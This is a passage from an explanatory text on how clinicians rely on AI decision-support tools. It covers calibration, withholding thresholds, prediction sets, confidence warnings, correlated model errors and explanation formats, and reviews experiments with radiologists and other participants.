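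The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right proposal as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The tool that gives every scan the same confidence scores 0.090 and the tool with four groups scores 0.071, although both have a calibration error of zero.

Ding's main audit shows that consistency across repeated answers, a plausible measure of confidence, can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In a graduate course, 53 participants asked models from the GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of these consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when asked to reason step by step, got 28% of its consistent answers wrong.

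These percentages come from old models answering very hard questions, some of which may have faulty answer keys, so they do not apply to a current medical tool. But Ding found a similar pattern in a small check of newer models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three he tested, and 36% of its consistent answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model can repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. When Ding shuffled the order of the answer options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of the questions.

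### Unfamiliar inputs and cases outside the intended use

A calibration test applies only to cases like those in the test. If a clinic gives the scan tool an image from a new type of scanner, or a scan of the wrong body part, the classifier still divides 100% between "tumour" and "no tumour" because it has no third answer, and it may put 97% on one of them. Repeated sampling often fails on such cases too, since a gap in the model's training can produce the same wrong answer every time.

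Calibration can also fail when every image looks familiar but the mix of patients has changed. Suppose a tool flags 90% of scans with tumours and clears 90% of scans without them. In a specialist clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, it flags 270 patients with tumours and 70 without, so 79% of its "tumour suspected" proposals are right. In a screening programme where only 30 of 1,000 people have a tumour, it flags 27 people with tumours and 97 without, so 22% of these proposals are right. If the developers calibrated the tool in the clinic, it would show the screening programme 79% confidence for proposals that are mostly wrong. The programme has to recalibrate the tool on its own cases.

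Developers can stop some unsuitable cases before the model runs. The simplest checks are fixed rules based on the tool's intended use. For example, a tool tested on adults' chest scans from four types of scanner can reject a child's scan, a scan from any other type of scanner, or a record missing a required field. Such rules check each case against the statement of intended patients and inputs that the FDA recommends.

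Other checks measure how far a case lies from the model's training cases. The software turns each image into a list of numbers, finds the most similar training images and computes the distance to them. The developers choose a cut-off, for example the distance that 99% of ordinary scans stay within. With this cut-off, the tool would wrongly refuse about 10 of every 1,000 ordinary scans. It would also let through any scan that resembles the training images but shows a disease they did not include, and the model could then make a wrong proposal with high confidence.

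### Withholding as an algorithm

Withholding combines the checks with the confidence figure. For each case, the software:

1. checks that the case falls within the tool's intended use, and otherwise shows no proposal and gives the reason
2. runs the model to get a proposal and a raw confidence score
3. converts the raw score into a calibrated chance *p* that the proposal is right, using local cases with known answers
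4. compares *p* with a threshold *t*
5. shows the proposal if *p* is at least *t*, and otherwise hides it and asks the person to decide alone

The software should record the hidden proposals too, so that the organisation can later check whether it hid the right ones.

A higher threshold hides more errors but leaves more cases without help. In the example with four groups, a threshold of 73% hides the 100 scans with 52% confidence. The number of wrong proposals on the screen falls from 100 to 52, but the radiologist also loses 52 correct proposals. A threshold of 95% leaves only 12 wrong proposals, but the radiologist must read 400 scans without help, including 312 on which the tool would have been right. Researchers plot this trade-off as a risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate among the displayed proposals for each share of cases covered. The curve describes only the tool, so to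 choose a threshold, an organisation also needs to know how well people decide alone and how often they follow the tool.

### A simple model for choosing the threshold

The following simplified model was made for this text. Let *p* be the chance that the proposal is right and *h* the chance that the person would be right alone, and assume that these two events are independent. The person forms a view before seeing the proposal. If the proposal differs from that view, the person switches to it with probability *s* if it is right and *w* if it is wrong.

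The proposal helps when it is right, the person is wrong and the person switches, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *h*)*s*. It harms when it is wrong, the person is right and the person switches, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)*hw*. In all other cases, the proposal does not change whether the decision is right. Showing it therefore raises accuracy when

*p*(1 − *h*)*s* > (1 − *p*)*hw*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

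*p* > *hw* / [*hw* + (1 − *h*)*s*]

With *h* = 0.8, *s* = 0.75 and *w* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73. If *s* = *w*, they cancel out, so someone who switches equally often to right and wrong proposals benefits only from a tool that is more accurate than they are (*p* > *h*).

These values reproduce the radiologist in the earlier example. She agrees with a right proposal when her own view is right (80%) or when it is wrong and she switches (15%), which makes 95%. She follows a wrong one when her own view is wrong (20%) or when it is right and she switches (40%), which makes 60%. If she would classify 800 of the 1,000 scans correctly alone, the tool raises her total to 895, although the tool alone would reach 900. Withholding can raise it further:

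| Threshold | Proposals shown | Wrong proposals shown | Error rate among those shown | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (show all) | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 895 |
| 73% | 900 | 52 | 5.8% | 906 |
| 85% | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 902 |
| 95% | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 883 |
| Hide all | 0 | 0 | – | 800 |

The radiologist and the tool together do better than either alone when the threshold is 73%. At 95%, nearly every displayed proposal is correct, but the radiologist makes more errors than she would if the tool showed every proposal. A developer who reports only the error rate among displayed proposals could make the 95% threshold look like the best choice.

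In the model, *h* is the same for every scan, but scans that are hard for the tool are often hard for people too. If the radiologist is right on only 60% of the scans in the low-confidence group, the threshold for that group falls to 0.50, and showing her the proposals with 52% confidence would help her slightly. An organisation should therefore measure how accurate its staff are on the cases where it plans to hide proposals, since their overall average can be misleading.

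The model also gives every error the same weight. Suppose a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A wrong "no tumour" proposal can cause a missed tumour, so the harm side of the inequality is multiplied by ten and the threshold for showing these proposals rises to 0.96. For "tumour suspected" proposals, the benefit side is multiplied by ten and the threshold falls to 0.21. A hospital with these priorities would show nearly every tumour warning and hide all but the most certain "no tumour" proposals.

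Real values of *s* and *w* can differ greatly from the example. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web-based experiment with dermatologists, participants whose own answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Participants whose own answer was right kept it against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%), so they gave it up in 14%. For someone with *h* = 0.8, these rates would put the threshold at about 0.85. Even a tool that is right 95% of the time would add only slightly more than one percentage point to this person's accuracy, because the person would so rarely switch from a wrong answer to the right one. Withholding doubtful proposals therefore mainly helps people who often follow wrong ones.

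### What people do when the tool withholds

The calculation assumes that a person whose tool withholds a proposal performs as well as one who has no tool. Many evaluations of withholding make the same assumption. In these evaluations, researchers collect the decisions of people and of an AI separately, then calculate what would happen if the people decided the cases where the AI withholds its proposal.

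*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure (severe difficulty breathing). The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), each with its own standard treatment. A patient could have any combination of them. The AI gave each cause a separate score from 0 to 100. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The screen showed all the scores to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, it replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you".

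On decisions where the AI's scores were wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the scores. In terms of the model above, the wrong scores made them give up about one in five of their right decisions. Withholding the scores recovered part of this loss, but clinicians then missed needed treatments more often than they had without any AI, especially if they had never used AI in their clinical work.

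Some clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the AI had found nothing, much as readers of mammograms may take an unmarked area to be safe. If so, they did this even though everyone in the group had to tick a box before starting to confirm that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition and that they should make their own assessment. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this illness, so a hospital could reduce total errors and still harm more patients.

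All clinicians saw the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison with unaided work. The experiment's design also favored withholding, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They hid every wrong score and only a few right ones. A real tool has to rely on its confidence figure, so it would leave some wrong scores on the screen and hide more right ones.

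If withholding itself lowers people's accuracy, the best threshold falls. Suppose the radiologist is right on 80% of scans when she works without a tool but only 75% when a tool withholds its proposal. In the simple model, this lowers the threshold from 0.73 to about 0.64.

Withholding some proposals can also change how people treat the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had participants make personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or gave it selectively. The researchers chose at random which advice to withhold and kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups, so any difference came from how people reacted to selective advice. When advice was selective, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of it, while the others tended to accept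 less.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of comparing each piece of advice with one's own judgment. People who think they know the subject make this comparison every time and tire of it. When they received constant advice, they accepted less of it as the experiment went on, and selective advice reduced that decline. People who feel unsure have to work harder when the advice is missing. All the advice in the experiment was appropriate, however, so accepting more of it could only help. With a real tool, people who become more willing to accept right proposals may also accept more of the wrong ones that get past the threshold.

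### Prediction sets

When a tool cannot distinguish between two likely diagnoses, it can show both instead of withholding both. A prediction set is a list of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 90%. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with almost any model that scores the possible answers.

Suppose a tool assigns probabilities to six skin diseases. The developers take 500 cases with known diagnoses that they did not use in training. They score each case as 1 minus the probability the tool assigned to the correct diagnosis, so higher scores are worse. They use the 451st-lowest score as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every disease to which the tool assigns a probability of at least 15%. The set may contain one disease in a clear case and four in a hard one.

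The 90% guarantee comes from ranking the cases by score. There are 501 cases, including the new patient. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 501st. The chance that it ranks in the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%, and whenever it does, the set contains the right diagnosis. The tool's probabilities don't need to be well calibrated. A poor model produces larger sets, but the same guarantee holds.

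The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 501 cases is equally likely. This assumption fails if the new patients come from another hospital with different diseases, or if a camera upgrade changes the images. The set would then look the same but contain the right diagnosis less often, possibly much less. Prediction sets therefore need the same checks for unfamiliar cases as ordinary confidence figures, and they need new calibration cases when conditions change.

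The 90% is also an average over patients. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 855 of 900 patients with light skin and 45 of 100 with dark skin, they meet the target overall but miss the right diagnosis for more than half of those with dark skin. Developers can calibrate each group separately if they have enough cases from each.

With only two possible answers, as in the scan example, a set that contains both has the same effect as withholding the proposal. With many answers, a short list can rule out most of them and still leave the choice to the person. But the guarantee applies only to the list, and the person may pick the wrong item from it. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) derives a minimum accuracy for a system that combines a prediction set with the judgments of several experts. The derivation assumes that the experts judge independently,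 which would be hard to maintain if they all saw the same list first and it misled them in the same way.

### The 2026 trial of warning signals

An organisation can also leave a doubtful proposal on the screen and add a warning. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues found that planted errors misled physicians trained to use AI. They tested warnings in a second randomised trial, which they posted as a preprint on 2 June 2026. All 72 physicians had been trained to use language models. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

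The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for each recommendation. The rating appeared as a number and as a traffic light. Three language models from different companies rated each recommendation, and the average of their ratings determined the colour. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the test accuracy were 85%, an average rating of 80% would produce a red light and 92% an orange one.

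The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The reviewers who scored the answers did not know which group each physician was in. This is good evidence that the two cues together helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. If the score averages all six cases and the cues helped only in the three with flawed recommendations, the gain on those three was about 15 points.

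The trial cannot show which cue produced the gain, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The cues are also not independent, since ChatGPT's test accuracy sets the boundary between red and orange. To separate their effects, researchers would need four groups: one shown no cue, one shown only the accuracy figure, one shown only the traffic light, and one shown both. A fifth group could see lights in random colours, which would test whether any coloured signal makes physicians check again.

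Other experiments suggest that telling people an AI's accuracy is not enough to make them rely on it appropriately. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, and explanations did not improve on that. If the AI performed as well as before, they could have reached about 76% by accepting all its answers. Knowing the AI's accuracy may still have helped, but participants relied on the AI less than its record justified.

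An AI's confidence in an individual answer affects people, though the effect can be small. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. There was no significant difference in their confidence, or in how much they said they relied on the AI, between those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. A difference of a quarter of a point in how sure people feel is also weak evidence about what they decide.

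Expressing doubt in words may work better than giving numbers in some settings. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model's first-person expressions of doubt reduced overreliance among people looking up information.

### When models share an error

The traffic light in the trial relies on other models to detect ChatGPT's errors. This works well if models make different errors. Suppose that each of three models gives a high rating to 20% of wrong recommendations. If their failures are independent, all three give a high rating to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of wrong recommendations. If they always fail on the same recommendations, the share is 20%.

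The registration names Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the three raters, so GPT-5.1 rated recommendations that had come from ChatGPT-5.1. This may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors, and a model can recognise a mistake that it would not have made. In a clinic, GPT-5.1 would have produced the wrong recommendations itself and would be more likely to rate them highly. The trial therefore probably overstates how often the light would turn red for errors in real use.

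*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share errors, using the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, answering questions with up to ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models. So although a more accurate rater would catch more errors, adding a second or third would help less than their individual accuracy suggests.

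Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. The overstatement was sometimes especially large for models from the grader's own company, which is a reason to keep GPT-5.1 off a panel that rates ChatGPT.

Part of this agreement comes from the questions, because some wrong options are tempting enough that even unrelated models would choose them more often than chance. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this across 38 models and ten sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, and counted only the agreement beyond what this would predict. On their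 scale, 0 is the agreement expected from tempting options and 1 is the maximum. The pairs whose writing was most alike averaged 0.167, and the least alike averaged 0.086.

Tieman and Markou measured likeness by compressing the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. Two texts share patterns if compressing them together saves a lot of space. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help, as pairs with similar and dissimilar meanings shared about equally many errors (0.141 and 0.139). Choosing raters whose writing differs in structure might therefore reduce shared errors somewhat, though the correlation was modest. In a hospital, a misleading symptom might lead every model to the same wrong diagnosis. The scale's correction would remove this as expected agreement, but the patient would still get the wrong diagnosis with the whole panel's support.

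A panel of models can be less accurate than its best member when the models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly. The paper concludes that improvement has to come from better individual models or from grounding, which means basing answers on source texts such as statutes.

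A panel that agrees on a wrong answer may also be more persuasive than a single tool. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people consulted three AI advisers on several kinds of task, and their confidence in their decisions rose on every kind. Presenting the advisers as human-like did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. A hospital that plans to use a panel should first test it on the tool's past errors and count how many every model rated highly, because in those cases the warning system gives the physician a reason to trust the wrong proposal.

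## Explanations, evidence and alternatives shown with a proposal

A red light or a low confidence figure can alert a radiologist to a doubtful proposal, but it doesn't show her where the mistake might be. Many tools therefore also display reasons for the proposal, arguments against it, or source evidence that the user can check. Some researchers would leave out the proposal and show only the evidence for and against each possible answer.

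### One spot on a scan in four formats

Suppose a patient has a 9-millimetre spot in the upper left lung. The spot is a scar from tuberculosis, but the scan tool proposes "tumour suspected".

| Content | What the screen shows | What the radiologist has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the proposal | "Tumour suspected. The spot has an irregular edge and lies in the upper lung, where many tumours occur." | Decide whether the reasons are true and whether they are enough |
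| Source evidence | "Tumour suspected", with the spot marked and the patient's scan from three years ago beside it | Compare the two scans and notice that the spot has not grown |
| Arguments against the proposal | "Tumour suspected. Against this: the patient once had tuberculosis, which can leave similar scars." | Weigh the objection, and perhaps look for an older scan |
| Evidence for several options, with no recommendation | Tumour: irregular edge (for), no growth in three years (against). Scar: past tuberculosis and no growth (for). Active infection: no fever (against). | Compare the options and choose one herself |

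Both reasons in the first row are true, but they support a wrong answer, so a radiologist who confirms them has checked the explanation but not the diagnosis. The explanation omits the lack of growth, which would correct her, because that fact does not support the proposal. The older scan reveals the mistake quickly if the system retrieves it and she looks at it. In the last format she has no answer to accept, so she must compare the scans herself in every case, including the many in which the tool would have been right.

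### Why a fluent explanation can make a wrong proposal more convincing

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. People may treat an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent, whatever the explanation contains. Giving reasons for one answer also keeps people's attention on that answer, which can strengthen anchoring.

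Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, reports that even people who engage with explanations can become overconfident, because they believe they have understood them. He cites a study by Eiband and colleagues which found that this can happen even when the explanation contains no useful information. Language models make the problem worse because they can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, so a reader who judges quality by fluency cannot tell a justification for a right answer from one for a wrong answer.

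### When checking costs less than solving the case

Explanations reduce overreliance in some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking a proposal against the benefit of getting the answer right. By their account, an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem unaided, but changes little if the two take similar effort. In one of their examples, an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains the total by listing the calories in each ingredient, but judging the list takes about as much work as guessing the total.

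Suppose, with invented figures, that one proposal in ten is wrong and a radiologist would spend 20 minutes to avoid one error. A check that always finds the error is worth up to two minutes of her time per scan (0.1 × 20). If she needs five minutes to read a scan from scratch and four minutes to verify a written explanation, neither is worth doing. If she can check the proposal by comparing two marked images in 30 seconds, that is worth doing. On an easy scan that she can read in one minute, she would check the proposal without an explanation, so providing one adds little.

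Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI proposed one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

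In the first experiment (340 people), the highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares) but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. The second experiment compared the highlighted path with a list of directions such as "left, up, right", using 170 new participants and 170 from the first. People followed more wrong proposals with the written directions than with the highlighted path, and an additional analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation. Both formats described the same path, so the difference in effort probably explains the result.

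The third experiment made errors even easier to see. In one version, shown to only 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong exit, but with so few people the true rate could well be above zero. In the fourth experiment (114 people), participants followed fewer wrong proposals when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. The fifth (76 people) measured how much pay people would give up to receive an explanation. They gave up more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

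The results fit the account well, but mazes are unusually easy to check because a path through a wall proves that the AI is wrong. An irregular edge on a lung scan proves nothing by itself. Many image tools highlight the areas that most influenced the model, but a tool can highlight the right area and still misjudge it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also designed their explanations to be accurate, and acknowledge that real explanations often are not. The closest medical equivalent to the highlighted path is the three-year-old scan, because it can settle the question quickly.

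The form of an explanation should therefore depend on what the user can verify. In another experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, showing users partial solutions reduced their reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, and showing complete solutions reduced it further. Complete solutions take longer to read but leave the user less to work out.

### Radiologists and three formats of language-model advice

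*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) compared explanation formats among 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or more CT or MRI images, and typed the diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (known as chain of thought).

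| Advice | Model's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed | Right diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% | 91–94% |

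The ranges in the last two columns cover cases where the accompanying text was right and cases where it was wrong. For the list, following the advice means choosing the first diagnosis.

Radiologists were most accurate overall when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped them notice the model's mistakes. The figures for wrong diagnoses support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, no better than the 25% to 31% they followed with little or no explanation. The 30% also comes from only 92 readings, because the model was wrong on just four of the 20 cases in this format and 23 radiologists read each one.

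Much of the step-by-step group's advantage over the group shown the bare diagnosis may have causes other than the displayed reasoning. The model was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists followed more of its right diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model was right, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two groups with advice. But when they compared only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where advice could make the most difference. It also leaves few cases, so a real benefit could have gone undetected.

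Radiologists did worst on wrong proposals when shown the list. In three of the seven cases in which its first diagnosis was wrong, the right one appeared further down, yet radiologists mostly chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so doctors stop considering others. That might explain the errors in the four cases in which the right diagnosis was missing, but not in the three in which it was listed. The order may also have mattered, since the diagnosis rated most likely came first. However, the model made its mistakes on partly different cases in each format, so some of the gap between formats may come from how convincing the mistakes were.

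Doctors might also simply take the first item in a prediction set. A hospital could test this by showing some doctors the items in random order and counting how often they still choose the first.

### Source evidence that people can open

In a question-answering experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, participants relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed sources, but they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, who describe the experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), suspect that the sources' good reputation influenced participants more than their content did.

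In a study published in January 2026, Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the proposal. They asked 208 online participants to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model predicted "true" or "false" and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents on which the model had based its prediction. They then had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that half of the predictions were wrong.

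One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty figure. Participants used 39.5% of the wrong predictions with the verdict explanation, 32.1% with the uncertainty explanation and 35.5% with neither. They used between 71% and 76% of the right predictions. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the study gives no clear evidence that either explanation helped or hurt.

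Participants used the evidence much more than people in earlier studies did. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Showing the documents on the same screen probably made checking easier, though the time spent on each claim and the subject matter may also have contributed. Explanations replaced some of this checking, as 83% of participants who saw no explanation opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. Participants who trusted the AI less also tended to report using the evidence more.

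The study cannot show how much the evidence reduced overreliance, because every group could open it. To measure that, researchers would need to hide the documents from some participants. Choosing "do more research" also led only to a follow-up question, whereas a working fact-checker would have to do the research. The tool was wrong half the time, which gave participants far more reason to doubt it than an accurate tool would.

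In trial sessions for the experiment, Warren and colleagues first asked people to decide whether the claim was true. They often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction. When evidence is short and decisive, a user may hardly need the proposal. In a hospital, the relevant evidence might be one line in a 200-page record, and a tool that finds that line saves time even if the doctor ignores its diagnosis.

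Evidence can also mislead. In a study by Warren and colleagues that removed the names of sources, some participants judged documents by whether they contained statistics. A system could also select only passages that support its answer. Participants often noticed when an explanation did not match the documents, but this would be harder with longer or more technical material.

### Arguments against the proposal and second opinions

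An explanation of why a tool rejected other answers does not give the user arguments against the tool's own answer. In Miller's account, a contrastive explanation supports the recommendation and refutes the alternatives. For the lung spot, the explanation might be that a scar usually has a smoother edge than this spot does. A counter-argument has to give evidence against "tumour suspected", such as the patient's history of tuberculosis.

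The uncertainty explanations in the fact-checking study came close to this. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as building it required. The model judged the claim false with 31% certainty. The explanation listed one passage that contradicted the claim and two that supported parts of it, and showed how each affected the model's certainty. Participants who saw such explanations used the fewest wrong predictions, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some participants found the explanations contradictory or confusing.

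Designers can also phrase an objection as a question, such as "Has the spot grown since the last scan?" Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged information better when an AI presented its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback. A question also gives the radiologist something specific to check.

Counter-arguments can also make people doubt correct proposals. If the scan tool shows an objection to each of its 1,000 proposals, 900 of which are right, the radiologist may start to reject good proposals or learn to skip the objections. Showing objections only for proposals with lower confidence would limit this problem, if errors are more likely among those proposals.

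A second tool can focus attention in a similar way. Suppose two tools each get 100 of 1,000 scans wrong, and their errors are independent. They then make the same mistake on about 10 scans and disagree on about 180. A radiologist who looks closely at those 180 would see 90 of the first tool's 100 errors. If the tools share 50 errors, they disagree on only 100 scans, and the second tool gives the same wrong answer for half of the first tool's errors. Language models in particular often share errors.

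### Evidence for every option, without a recommendation

Miller proposes a larger change, which he illustrates with two imagined friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have good judgment. Bluster always announces what he thinks is best and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster, but this doesn't show which friend would help them decide better.

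Miller calls support like Prudence's "evaluative AI". He argues that experts usually form a few hypotheses by intuition and then look for evidence that supports or refutes each one. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing attention on one answer. An evaluative tool lets the doctor choose which hypotheses to examine, or helps narrow them down to a manageable number. It makes no recommendation that the doctor could follow blindly or reject out of distrust.

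Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a tool using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x* of the case, it is

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of scars but 5% of other lung spots stay the same size for three years. The lack of growth then has a weight of log(60/5), or about 2.5, for a scar. If 5% of tumours and 50% of other spots stay the same size, its weight for a tumour is log(5/50), or about −2.3. The doctor can ignore a feature she considers irrelevant. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the same measure to skin images and displays the positive and negative evidence for each possible diagnosis.

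Leaving out the recommendation does not remove the model's influence. If all the answers were equally likely before anyone examined the case, the model's choice is the answer with the highest total weight of evidence. A user who adds up the evidence will often arrive at the hidden proposal, even when it is wrong.

Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 members of the public, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The model was wrong on half of the houses. One group saw the model's answer with the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices.

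| Display | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | Chose another answer when the model was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 minutes |
| Evidence for the hidden proposal | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence for all three prices reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and increased rejection of right ones by about 7 points. Participants also estimated each price's likelihood slightly more accurately. Hiding the proposal and showing only the evidence for it worked badly, because participants could not easily tell which price the evidence supported and often ignored it.

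In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence for every price used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But all participants chose "medium" for one house when the right answer was "high". All the evidence for that house favoured a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one.

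*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations. Le and colleagues found no difference in time, but their participants had only three options and six features to consider. A doctor with ten possible diagnoses and a long patient record would have much more to read.

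People may also lose the benefit of right proposals. Suppose the rates from the house-price experiment applied to a tool that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Replacing its proposals with evidence for every option would stop people from following about 21 wrong answers, but they would reject about 60 more right ones. Even if all 21 of those cases ended in a right decision, there would be about 39 fewer right decisions in total. On these figures, the change would increase right decisions only if the tool were wrong in more than about 24% of cases. The real threshold would be higher, because people who avoid the tool's wrong answer sometimes choose another wrong one. The rates might also change if people knew how accurate the tool was.

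Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. A radiologist who reads hundreds of screening scans with an accurate tool would probably do better with proposals and a quick way to check them. Evidence for every option suits a team of specialists discussing one puzzling patient, because the tool's first answer is much less likely to be right in such a case.

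## Having the person decide before seeing the proposal

A hospital can show the radiologist every proposal but change when she sees it, or what she must do before accepting it. These controls are forms of cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI proposals in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people rarely think through each proposal and its explanation, and instead form a general rule about when to follow the tool. A forcing step is meant to interrupt their use of that rule when they make a decision.

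### Four forcing steps and the errors they target

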